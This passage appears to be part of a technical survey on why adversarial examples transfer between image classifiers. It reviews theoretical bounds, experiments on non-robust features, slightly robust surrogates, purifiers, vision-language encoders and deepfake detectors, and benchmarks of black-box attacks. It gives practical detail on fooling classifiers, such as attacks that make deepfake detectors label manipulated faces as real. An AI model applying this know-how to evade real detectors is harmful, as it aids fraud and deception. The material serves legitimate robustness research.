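With a cosine of 0.01, the target's gradient must therefore change by no more than 2% of its length over the whole step. Real gradients change far more. Ilyas and colleagues found a cosine of 0.9 between gradients at successive steps of an attack, which means a change of about 45% in a single step.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found the same limit in a different way in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Many networks use rectified linear units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Such a network is exactly linear in a region around each image. For one small digit classifier, they searched this region for adversarial examples with an $L_2$ change of up to 5 and found none for any image they tested. A one-step gradient-sign attack always succeeded, so its adversarial examples must lie outside the linear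 region.

So the formula shows that adversarial examples can transfer between models whose gradients are nearly perpendicular, but it doesn't prove that they transfer for the reason it describes. It also can't predict a transfer rate without each image's cosine and boundary distance.

### Tests on small models

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained strongly and weakly regularised versions of six kinds of classifier, including support vector machines (which maximise the gap between two classes), neural networks and random forests. Regularisation limits how closely a model fits its training data. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits each.

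Within each kind of classifier that has gradients, the weakly regularised version had larger gradients and was easier to fool. Gradient size predicted vulnerability less well across kinds, and the classifier with the largest gradients was not the most vulnerable. One reason may be that the formula describes loss rather than misclassification. Multiplying all of a model's logits by ten makes its margin ten times as steep but doesn't move the decision boundary.

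Strongly regularised models were better surrogates on average, even with only a fifth of the training data. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the variance of the surrogate's loss, a third factor that isn't in the formula. This variance is how much the loss at a given image changes when the surrogate is retrained on new data. If it is high, an attack may find a peak in the loss that exists only in that surrogate.

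Gradient alignment also correlated with the ratio of the target's errors under transfer to its errors under white-box attack, as the formula predicts. But each digit image has only 784 values, and in that many dimensions even the cosine between two random vectors is typically around 0.036 in magnitude. The test supports the formula for small, fairly smooth models but does not show how well it holds for large networks.

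Random forests have no gradients, so the formula doesn't apply to them, yet attacks on the digits transferred to them well. One tree branched on whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack changed the branch taken by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Forests were much more robust in a second test, on Android malware, because the attacker could add at most 30 features to each program, which left many of the trees unaffected.

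### Counting shared directions

A single gradient allows for many successful directions. The squared cosines between a gradient and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If every direction needs a cosine of at least $c$, the number of directions $k$ must satisfy $kc^2 \le 1$, so

$$k \le \frac{1}{c^2}$$

Tramèr and colleagues prove that spreading the directions evenly around the gradient always reaches this limit, rounded down, as long as $k$ doesn't exceed the number of input values. On the linear account, $c$ is the distance to the boundary divided by the length of the step. The paper prints the equivalent ratio upside down. In the ImageNet illustration $c$ is 0.01, so 10,000 perpendicular directions could all succeed. Several surrogates could then have gradients perpendicular to one another, and a step along each gradient could still fool the target.

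Tramèr and colleagues used this construction to estimate how many directions two MNIST networks share, with $L_2$ changes of up to 5. Between two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate, of which 25 also fooled the target. Random combinations of the directions fooled the target 89% of the time. Between two convolutional networks, the numbers were only 15 and 2, though the paper is often cited for the figure of 25. The shared region is better described as a cone than as a subspace, because under the linear approximation, reversing a direction that raises the loss would lower it.

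Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, later found a matching construction for $L_\infty$ budgets.

The boundaries of the two models also tend to lie close together. In the direction of an adversarial example, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image and 0.32 from the target's boundary. The gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63 when the target had gone through an early form of adversarial training. A change of length 5 is more than long enough to cross both boundaries.

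### A condition on the data

Counting directions still takes two particular models. Tramèr and colleagues also looked for a property of the data that would make transfer unavoidable. They consider two-class models of the form

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed transformation of the image. In a neural network, $\phi$ is every layer except the last. Their attack doesn't use a surrogate at all. It takes the average image of each class and pushes every picture in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. If this push fools two different models, it transfers between them.

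Let $v$ be half the difference between the two class averages after the transformation $\phi$. The theorem has two conditions. The cosine $\Delta$ between $w$ and $v$ must be much larger than the model's error rate. And the push must still point roughly along $v$ once $\phi$ has transformed the image. If it moves the transformed image by $p$ lengths of $v$ towards the other class and by $q$ lengths sideways, the requirement is

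$$\mathbb{E}[p] \ge 1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}|q|$$

Moving an average image by one length takes it to the midpoint between the classes, and the rest of the movement makes up for any sideways movement that helps the model.

The table shows what happened with 3s and 7s from MNIST and a push of length 4.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | $\Delta$ | Second condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
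| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | no |

The theorem shows only that the push fools the model "with non-zero probability", which could mean one image in a million. It doesn't predict rates such as the 39% in one row and 51% in another. The theorem also doesn't cover the convolutional network, the type closest to modern image classifiers, yet that network still misclassified 24% of the pushed digits.

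The proof also wrongly assumes that the cosine between $w$ and the sideways direction is at most $1 - \Delta$, when the true limit is $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$. For instance, if $w$ lies halfway between the two directions, both cosines are 0.71, but the proof's limit for the second is 0.29. Correcting this raises the factor in front of $\mathbb{E}|q|$ from 0.96 to 1.69 for the quadratic model. The linear model is unaffected because it has no sideways movement, but the quadratic model and the fully connected network would need rechecking.

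The attack also works on Android malware data, where changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average cut accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

### A dataset on which transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues used a dataset they built to show that adversarial examples made on one model may not fool another, even when both models are accurate and easy to fool. They again began with 3s and 7s, where gradient attacks transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then gave two pixels in the centre special values, with opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7.

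The product of these two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can compute products, so it relies on them. A linear model can't, so it goes on using the shape of the digit. Each model remains easy to fool, the linear one by an ordinary gradient attack and the quadratic one by a change of sign in the centre, but neither attack works on the other model. (The paper describes flipping the signs of both pixels. That would leave the product unchanged, so presumably the attack flips one.)

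Combining the two changes fools both models, so an attacker whose ensemble included both kinds of model would still succeed. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves the same way.

### Bounds from gradient similarity and smoothness

In *TRS*, Yang and colleagues (2021; not the team behind SEA) tried to find upper and lower bounds on the transfer probability. They assumed that both models are smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. Networks of rectified linear units don't satisfy this for any $\beta$, because their gradients jump wherever two linear pieces meet.

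Their lower bound for targeted attacks is easiest to read when the attack always fools the surrogate and neither model makes ordinary mistakes. It then becomes

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge \frac{d_s - d_t - r\sqrt{2 - 2S}}{r - d_t}$$

Here $r$ is the $L_2$ budget and $S$ is the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients, over all images and labels. The square root is the distance between two gradients of length one whose cosine is $S$. Dividing the fall in loss that the attack needs by the length of the gradient gives a distance. $d_s$ is the smallest such distance on the surrogate over all images, minus an allowance for curvature, and $d_t$ is the largest on the target, plus the same allowance.

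Both distances are useful only between 0 and $r$, so the bound is positive only if the square root is below 1, which requires $S > 0.5$. Even the average cosines between ImageNet networks were at most 0.04. With $S = 0.04$, the lower bound on the transfer probability is at best −39%.

The bound also guarantees nothing when the surrogate and the target are the same network, even though transfer is then certain. In that case $d_s$ is a minimum and $d_t$ a maximum over the same set of images, so $d_s - d_t$ can't be positive. Yang and colleagues treat the part of the bound that doesn't involve $S$ as a positive constant and conclude that transfer rises with gradient similarity. This is plausible, but a bound that stays at or below zero doesn't support it.

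The upper bound is more informative. If two gradients point in different directions, no single change can go far along both. For both models to fail, at least one of them must therefore have had a fairly high loss on the original image, and a well-trained model has few such images. In symbols,

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_s + \xi_t}{\ell_{\min} - rG\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+S'}{2}}\right) - \beta r^2}$$

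where $\xi_s$ and $\xi_t$ are the models' average losses on ordinary images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either gives the attacker's chosen class on any original image, $G$ is the largest gradient length and $S'$ is the largest cosine. The bound holds only while the denominator is positive.

Gradient similarity also has only a small effect on this bound. The bracket is 2 when the gradients are identical and 1.71 when they are always perpendicular, so perpendicular gradients extend the guarantee to a budget only about 17% larger. If the bound shows that transfer is rare, it usually also shows that white-box attacks are rare. A single ambiguous image can make $\ell_{\min}$ so low that the bound no longer applies.

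Yang and colleagues also trained groups of models that classify together. On CIFAR-10, a group trained only to have perpendicular gradients lost all its accuracy under a white-box attack that changed pixel values by 0.01. A group also trained to be smooth kept 50.5%, and it resisted transfer attacks better than the groups it was compared with. This fits the idea that perpendicular gradients aren't enough by themselves. But smoothing also makes each model harder to fool directly, so the test doesn't show whether the models have fewer weaknesses in common or just fewer weaknesses overall.

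An appendix contains a bound that does not use gradients. Suppose each model has an error rate of at most $e$, and the probability of any event differs by at most $\rho$ between attacked and ordinary images. Then the models disagree on at most a fraction $2e + \rho$ of the attacked images. The proof is correct, but the result has no bearing on real adversarial examples. The attacked model misclassifies ordinary images with probability at most $e$, but a successful attack that preserves the images' true classes raises that probability to nearly 1. So $\rho$ must be close to 1, and the bound allows the models to disagree on nearly all the attacked images.

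### Bounds for ensembles

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the surrogates as a sample from a population of models. It defines the transferability error of an image as the gap between its average loss over that population and the highest average loss that any image within the budget could reach. An image with zero error transfers as well as any image within the budget can, but models may still classify it correctly.

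With squared loss and a true label $y$ of 1 or −1, the average loss over the population splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - y)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[f] - y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

Yao and colleagues call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity, and they advise attackers to choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. The identity is correct, but it doesn't support the advice about diversity. Suppose outputs range from −1 to 1 and the true label is 1. If the attack drives every model to −1, the loss is 4 and the variance is 0. If it drives half of them to −1 and fails on the rest, which stay at 1, the failures raise the variance to its maximum of 1 but lower the loss to 2.

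In their experiments, the variance hardly mattered. They trained 54 small networks on each of several datasets, attacked them in groups and tested the resulting adversarial examples on a ResNet-18. The variance was about a tenth of the loss as the attack progressed, and about a hundredth of the loss when they added surrogates on CIFAR-10.

Their main theorem bounds the transferability error for $N$ surrogates. If the surrogates are independent and no loss exceeds $M$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

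$$\text{error} \le 4R_N + M\sqrt{\frac{36}{N}\ln\frac{4\sqrt{2}}{\delta}}$$

The complexity term $R_N$ measures how easily a single input can give high losses on a random half of the surrogates and low losses on the others. It is large when an attack can overfit to some of the surrogates. Yao and colleagues show that, for fully connected networks, it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and grows with the product of the layers' weight sizes. Terms of this form also appear in proofs about how well a trained model handles new data, but with the roles of models and data swapped. The $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate resembles the one in Liu and colleagues' scaling theorem.

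The bound is far too loose to use. For a 95% guarantee, $\delta$ = 0.05 and the second term is about $M\sqrt{170/N}$. The error can't exceed $M$, so the theorem is uninformative for fewer than about 170 surrogates, even if $R_N$ is zero. With the 64 surrogates of the largest ensemble experiment, the second term is $1.6M$. Reducing it to a tenth of $M$ would take about 17,000 surrogates.

Some of the assumptions are also doubtful. The target has to come from the same population as the surrogates, which is reasonable for another public ImageNet network but not for a private model with unknown training data. The attack must find the best image against the ensemble, and gradient methods don't guarantee that. The loss must also have an upper limit $M$, which ordinary cross-entropy doesn't have.

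For dependent surrogates, the full theorem adds a term that measures how far their joint distribution is from that of independent draws. This penalty is sensible, but the worked example contains an error. Yao and colleagues suppose that a few models matter and the rest are copies drawn from them, but their calculation lets the copies vary freely, which makes them almost independent. They therefore conclude that the bound still shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. With true copies it can't, because attacking a thousand copies of one network is the same as attacking it once.

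The theorem also suggests that simpler surrogates are better, at least when the attack overfits. Yao and colleagues tested this by capping the size of the surrogates' weights and measuring the targets' average accuracy after the attack. The attack worked best with a moderate cap, which left accuracy at 78%, compared with 92% for the tightest cap and 80% for the loosest. On ImageNet, they retrained three surrogates in a way that reduced their weights, and the momentum attack's success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 66.0% to 68.9%. Some simplification helps, but the theorem can't be used to work out how much.

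## Experiments that vary what two models have in common

The proofs show how similar two models must be for adversarial examples to transfer, but not what makes them similar. Models can share an architecture, training data, starting weights or a training method. An experimenter who trains the models can change one of these and keep the others fixed, which is rarely possible when comparing published models.

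### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that transfer comes largely from the data. (Ilyas also led the NES and bandit studies.) They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change $\delta$ within the budget:

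$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_\delta\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. If $y f(x)$ averages 0.2 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every image, the average falls to −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong class. In ordinary training, a network learns useful features whether or not they are robust. Two networks trained on similar data should therefore learn many of the same non-robust features, and a change that flips them in one network should also flip them in the other.

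To test whether adversarial changes contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified it as the next class in a fixed order. They then relabelled the image with that class, so images of dogs were labelled as frogs. The $L_2$ budget was 0.5, small enough that the images looked the same. A new network trained on this set classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had relied on the features people can see, it would have classified dogs as frogs and scored close to zero.

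A repeat of the test used images altered to fool an adversarially trained network, which should rely on few non-robust features. The new network's predictions matched only 5.8% of the true labels but 65.5% of the shifted ones, so this time it had learned from the visible content.

With wrong labels picked at random instead of in a fixed order, accuracy on the true labels rose to 63.3%. This version is less convincing, because an attack can also add faint traces of robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) calculated that, with random labels, such traces could account for an accuracy of at least 23.5%, out of 88%. These traces can't explain the fixed-order result, where the visible content of every image contradicts its label.

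The evidence linking this to transfer comes from five architectures trained on the fixed-order set. Those that scored higher on ordinary test images were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50. This is a correlation among five designs, and some may be more sensitive to faint patterns whichever surrogate is used. Repeating the test with a different surrogate would show whether the ranking changes.

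Wallace (2019) shows in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can also learn from unaltered images whose labels are all wrong, and regards the relabelling result as a special case of learning from a model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that both experiments pass features from one model to another. For example, a model that links green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass as a frog, and a network trained on that label can learn the same link.

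### Adversarial examples that don't transfer

The main objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. The attack minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

where $f$ is the attacked ResNet-18, $t$ the chosen wrong class and $y$ the true class. The $f_i$ are ten more ResNet-18s trained from different random starting weights. The first term makes $f$ predict the wrong class and the second keeps the other ten right. Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the fixed-order relabelling experiment with them.

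| Attack (CIFAR-10) | Fools the attacked network | Gives a new network the chosen class | True labels right after training on the examples | Shifted labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8 levels | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Built not to transfer, 8 levels | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, $L_2$ of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Built not to transfer, $L_2$ of 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

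The ordinary rows also show that a random restart alone can prevent transfer. In the first row, nearly half of the targeted examples failed to transfer between models with the same architecture and training data.

Nakkiran concludes that networks have both kinds of weakness, features that they share and "bugs" specific to one network. Engstrom and colleagues agree and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They add that Nakkiran's examples fit the trend among the five architectures, since the examples don't transfer and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

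Nakkiran's test is better evidence for the link than the original correlation, because it kept the architecture, images and budget the same and varied only the kind of change. But besides removing features of the wrong class, the second term of the loss makes the image look more like the true class to the other ten networks, which contradicts the new label. This would lower accuracy on the true labels even if some features of the wrong class remained.

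Adversarial examples can arise even when the data contain no non-robust features. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on this task, where black is −1 and white is 1. After the ResNet memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel fooled it on almost every test image.

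Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common each kind is. They trained four extra copies of each attacked network from different starting weights and measured how far an attack changed the copies' average output. Small perturbations produced many examples that barely affected the copies, while most examples made with larger perturbations affected the copies too. This may be another reason the smallest changes in the 2013 experiments transferred so poorly, besides the fact that they stopped just past the surrogate's boundary.

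By this measure a bug is just an example that doesn't transfer, so the measure alone can't explain transfer. Crawford and colleagues also ran a more independent check, applying the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to finished adversarial examples. Weaknesses private to one model were evidently much more fragile under these changes. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, whereas 86% of those built by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one.

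The training objective also affects which features models share. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an adversarially trained network to make a robust version of CIFAR-10 and an ordinary network to make a non-robust version. They trained new models on each version with four methods, three of which learn from images without labels. In the worst case, the robust version gave 79% of the accuracy that the same method reached with natural images, and the non-robust version gave only 31%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between models trained on the same images by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method and not "real" features.

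### Slightly robust surrogates

If an attack transfers poorly because it exploits weaknesses that only the surrogate has, a surrogate with fewer of these weaknesses should work better. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) compared ResNet-50 surrogates adversarially trained on ImageNet against $L_2$ changes of up to $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ varying between 0 and 5 across surrogates. They randomly chose a class for each of 1,000 images, then used the logit loss to push the image towards that class with pixel changes of up to 16 levels. The table shows how often the target model gave the chosen class.

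| Target model | Ordinary surrogate | $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | $\epsilon$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Attacks on ordinary convolutional targets succeeded most often when the surrogate was robust to $L_2$ changes of about 0.1, and less often when it was more robust than that. A change of 0.1 is tiny. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, it moves each value by about 0.07 of a brightness level. Against adversarially trained targets, success kept rising as the surrogate became more robust.

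This is close to a controlled experiment, because the surrogates were all ResNet-50s trained on the same dataset. The attacks were also targeted, so general damage to the image can't explain the successes. However, the best value of $\epsilon$ may be different for other architectures.

To find out why only a little robustness helps, Springer and colleagues altered images so that the surrogate's last hidden layer responded to each one as it did to some other image. They measured whether the target's last hidden layer also responded similarly to the altered image and the other image. With VGG-16 as the target, the average cosine similarity between the two responses was 0.333 for an ordinary surrogate, 0.528 for a slightly robust one ($\epsilon$ = 0.1) and 0.333 again for a very robust one ($\epsilon$ = 5). The researchers suggest that slightly robust networks share features with every ordinary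 network they tested, while very robust ones ignore many non-robust features that ordinary networks use.

The rise and fall matches the attack results, but the hidden-layer test is itself a kind of transfer attack. It shows that slightly robust surrogates affect many of the target's features, but not how training made those features shared. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers one possibility, that many non-robust features respond to small but predictive parts of things people also recognise, such as a dog's nose. Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial training protects networks from private bugs as well as encouraging robust features, which suggests another possibility. A little training might remove most of the bugs but leave the shared non-robust features, which more training would then remove. Counting the bugs in Springer and colleagues' surrogates at each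 value of $\epsilon$ would test this.

### Robust models attacking each other

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports a larger comparison across architectures. They adversarially trained 36 networks against changes of up to 2 levels and downloaded weights for the ordinary versions. To test transfer, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions, which gives 32 pairs for each combination of training types. They ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 ImageNet images, with changes of up to 16 levels.

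Awad and colleagues report the targets' accuracy after the attack. Adversarially trained networks start with lower accuracy, so the last column, which isn't in the paper, shows the drop as a share of the original accuracy.

| Surrogate | Target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
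| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better against robust targets in all 32 pairs, by a very large margin. Against ordinary targets, their advantage was much smaller, and it disappeared in five pairs. Three of those five combined a small network with a larger one from the same family, such as DenseNet-121 with DenseNet-201, so a network from the target's own family can be the better surrogate when the target is ordinary.

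Architecture still matters among robust models. The adversarially trained ViT-Tiny cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained ViT-Base to 6.9%, while the three convolutional surrogates left it between 16.8% and 21.5%. (The paper's text gives 11.95% for the transformer pair, which doesn't match its own table.)

These results fit those of Springer and colleagues better than they first seem to. A change of 2 levels in every value has an $L_2$ length of about 3, far above the best value of 0.1. When Springer and colleagues used surrogates trained at $\epsilon$ = 3, the hidden-layer cosines for ordinary convolutional targets mostly returned to near those for an ordinary surrogate. We would therefore expect only a small gain against ordinary targets and a large one against robust targets. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of budget aren't equivalent.

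Awad and colleagues attribute the effect to adversarial training, but their robust and ordinary networks also differ in the rest of the training recipe. They trained all the robust convolutional networks with the same code and settings, but used the ordinary networks as their creators had trained them. Some of the transfer between robust models may come from that shared recipe. Training ordinary versions with the same code would separate the effect of the recipe from that of adversarial training.

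### Families of robust components

The limit of 16 levels is also a concern. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, by Wang and colleagues, points out that untargeted attacks this large may succeed by damaging the image, not by exploiting a weakness the models share. Awad and colleagues have no random-noise control to rule this out.

Wang and colleagues therefore used a limit of 4 levels and 500 images that every system got right. Projected gradient descent attacks transferred between four downloaded robust classifiers of different architectures 1.4% to 13.6% of the time, averaging 5.8%, which is far lower than would be expected from Awad and colleagues' results. But even white-box attacks fooled these classifiers only 14% to 42% of the time. Dividing each transfer rate by the target's white-box rate gives 10% to 32%. Attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 transferred to ordinary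 networks only 1.4% to 3.6% of the time, although white-box attacks on such networks nearly always succeed.

Both studies find that robust models share weaknesses, but their results differ on how serious this is. At 4 levels, a robust classifier still resists most transferred examples. Different teams trained the four classifiers, so they differ in more than architecture, and this part of the evidence is correlational.

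The pattern was stronger among image encoders for models that answer questions about pictures. Wang and colleagues kept the language model fixed and swapped the encoder, using CLIP and three robust encoders made by adversarially fine-tuning it. Attacks built with CLIP changed a correct answer to a wrong one on at most 0.6% of images when a robust encoder replaced CLIP. Attacks built with one robust encoder succeeded on 6.0% to 11.8% of images with another. Attacks transferred between two of these, FARE and SimCLIP, succeeded about nine-tenths as often as white-box attacks. The three robust encoders all started from CLIP's weights, so they share more than a robust training method. These shared starting weights can't fully explain the transfer, though, because CLIP's adversarial examples hardly transferred to the robust encoders.

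Wang and colleagues found the highest success rates among purifiers, which clean an image before an ordinary classifier processes it. An attack built without accounting for purification succeeded on an average of about 16% of images across eight purifiers. When they built the attack through a different purifier, a fast diffusion model called DDIM, the average rose to 79%. (They report 80.4%, which includes a system with no purifier.) The results depended heavily on which purifier was used to build the attack. Attacks built through a simple averaging filter almost always beat other filters, but they succeeded on only 7.4% of images against the diffusion purifier DiffPure.

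Every purifier in this test passed its output to the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had full access to that classifier. Using one classifier isolates the effect of the purifier, as Wang and colleagues intended, but because the attacker had access to it, the 79% figure doesn't apply to a system whose classifier is private.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

The experiment that separates the factors most cleanly uses a different task, telling real faces from manipulated ones. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 networks on this task, one for each combination of six backbones (the main network architecture), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of training images. This gives 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors. For each detector, they altered 2,000 manipulated images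 by up to 8 levels to make it classify them as real.

The experiments used two attacks. The first was a version of AutoAttack that combines two gradient-based methods with the Square Attack. The second, CW-EOT, lowers the margin averaged over small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise. To measure the effect of sharing a backbone, the experiments held the pretraining and training data of both detectors fixed and compared pairs that shared a backbone with pairs that didn't. They used the same approach for the other factors.

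| What the two detectors share | Extra success with AutoAttack (points) | Extra success with CW-EOT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

These effects are large compared with the average success rates over all pairs (7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT). All eight differences are statistically significant, but Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results would change if they retrained from a different random start. Many detectors also performed poorly on kinds of manipulation they hadn't been trained on. On a second set of real faces, their average AUC, a measure of accuracy where guessing scores 50%, was only 62.6%. Some of the images counted as correctly detected may therefore have been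 borderline and easy to flip.

The experiment doesn't show why the two attacks depend on different factors. Mamede and colleagues suggest that models with the same backbone respond similarly to small local changes, while models trained on the same data learn similar cues. CW-EOT averages over rotations and shifts, which may remove some of the detail that only one backbone responds to. That would fit the weaker backbone effect with CW-EOT. However, the researchers didn't measure gradients or internal features, and CW-EOT also differs from AutoAttack in other ways.

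None of the 60 detectors had adversarial training, so the large backbone effect need not contradict Wang and colleagues, who found almost no transfer between an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A shared backbone can greatly increase transfer between models trained in similar ways and still be far from enough when one of them is robust. An experiment that varied both the backbone and the training method would show how they interact.

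Mamede and colleagues also excluded surrogates with the target's backbone or its full set of manipulated training images, which left 30 or 40 surrogates per target. They then calculated how often at least one of these would succeed using both attacks, and the average was 64.5%. With two attacks per surrogate, an attacker might have to submit up to 80 versions of each image and find out which one worked.

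## Published attacks re-run under common settings

Most published success rates come from the researchers who invented the attack. They choose its settings, the attacks it is compared with and the networks it is tested on, and any of these choices can change which attack looks best. Since 2023, several teams have re-run dozens of attacks on the same images and networks, and some well-known results have not held up.

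### How comparisons mislead

Some attacks perform better because they use more computation. Variance tuning, a transfer attack, adds random noise to the image and computes 20 gradients at each step, while many of its rivals compute one. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) gave an ordinary iterated attack the same noise and number of gradients, and this simple baseline outperformed variance tuning. Similar baselines also outperformed two other attacks, IR and TAIG, so most of their advantage probably comes from averaging gradients over altered copies of the image.

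Other attacks perform better because they have more information. ODS-RGF takes its search directions from four surrogates, but the paper that introduced it compared it with the Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same surrogates in a hybrid attack that searches only on images whose transferred adversarial examples fail. This reduced the mean number of queries from 2,317 to 117, compared with 1,242 for ODS-RGF. If the failed images needed about 2,317 queries each, only about 5% of all images needed a search.

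The test set-up can also make every attack look stronger than it is. A deployed classifier usually resizes and crops an image before classifying it, but many experiments skip these steps. When Li and colleagues restored them in a test with a ResNet-50 surrogate, the targets' average accuracy under attack rose from 86.2% to 87.8%.

In their 2026 benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang and colleagues (not the team that tested purifiers and robust encoders) point out two more problems. The torchvision library now supplies ResNets trained with stronger data augmentation, which are more robust than the old ones, so results on the old weights may overstate the threat to current networks. Many experiments also never save the adversarial example as an image file. Saving it as a PNG rounds each pixel value, changing it by up to half a brightness level. This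 hardly matters if the attack changes values by 16 levels, but it could undo much of a one-level change. JPEG compression alters the image further.

### Attacks that query the target

*BlackboxBench* covers 29 attacks that query the target and 30 that rely on transfer, with a total of 14,950 evaluations. Among the 16 query attacks that use scores, it ranks MCG first and P-RGF close behind, but both are among the five that also use surrogate models. Of the attacks that use only scores, the Square Attack is the best random search and SignHunter is the best gradient-estimation method.

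*BlackboxBench* concludes that MCG, P-RGF, BASES and another surrogate-assisted attack, CG-Attack, beat the rest at every perturbation budget. Its figures don't quite support this at the smallest budget, where each pixel value may change by one level and MCG and the Square Attack both succeed on 31% of images. At a budget of 32 levels, every attack succeeds on 100% of images except NES, which succeeds on 79%, so results at large budgets are little help in deciding which attack is better.

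The attacks ranked in the same order on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, although results for individual images varied a great deal. The choice of target model mattered more than the choice of images. The newer ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 were harder for most attacks than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, so the very low query counts that researchers have reported on older networks may not carry over to newer ones.

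### When the target returns only its top scores

Only one attack in Suya and colleagues' survey, a version of NES, was designed for classifiers that return just their top-$k$ predictions, so they adapted the Square Attack to this setting as well. In targeted tests where the attacker saw only the top class and its score and could make at most 100,000 queries, the adapted attack clearly beat NES.

It still performed worse over most of that range than SignFlip, a label-only attack that ignores the score. Extra information can't make the problem harder, since an attacker can always discard it, so the result shows how little work has gone into this setting. With access to all the scores, the best attacks succeed almost every time within 10,000 queries.

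### Steps or minutes

Researchers usually give competing transfer attacks the same number of steps, often ten for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker cares about time instead. They ran targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, first for 100 steps and then for 30 minutes per batch of images. MIDI-FGSM was slightly worse than SMI-FGSM with equal steps, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better with equal time. Given enough steps, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%.

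The attacker can't easily tell when to stop. The examples fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, however, success peaked after about ten steps and then fell, even though the loss on the surrogates continued to improve.

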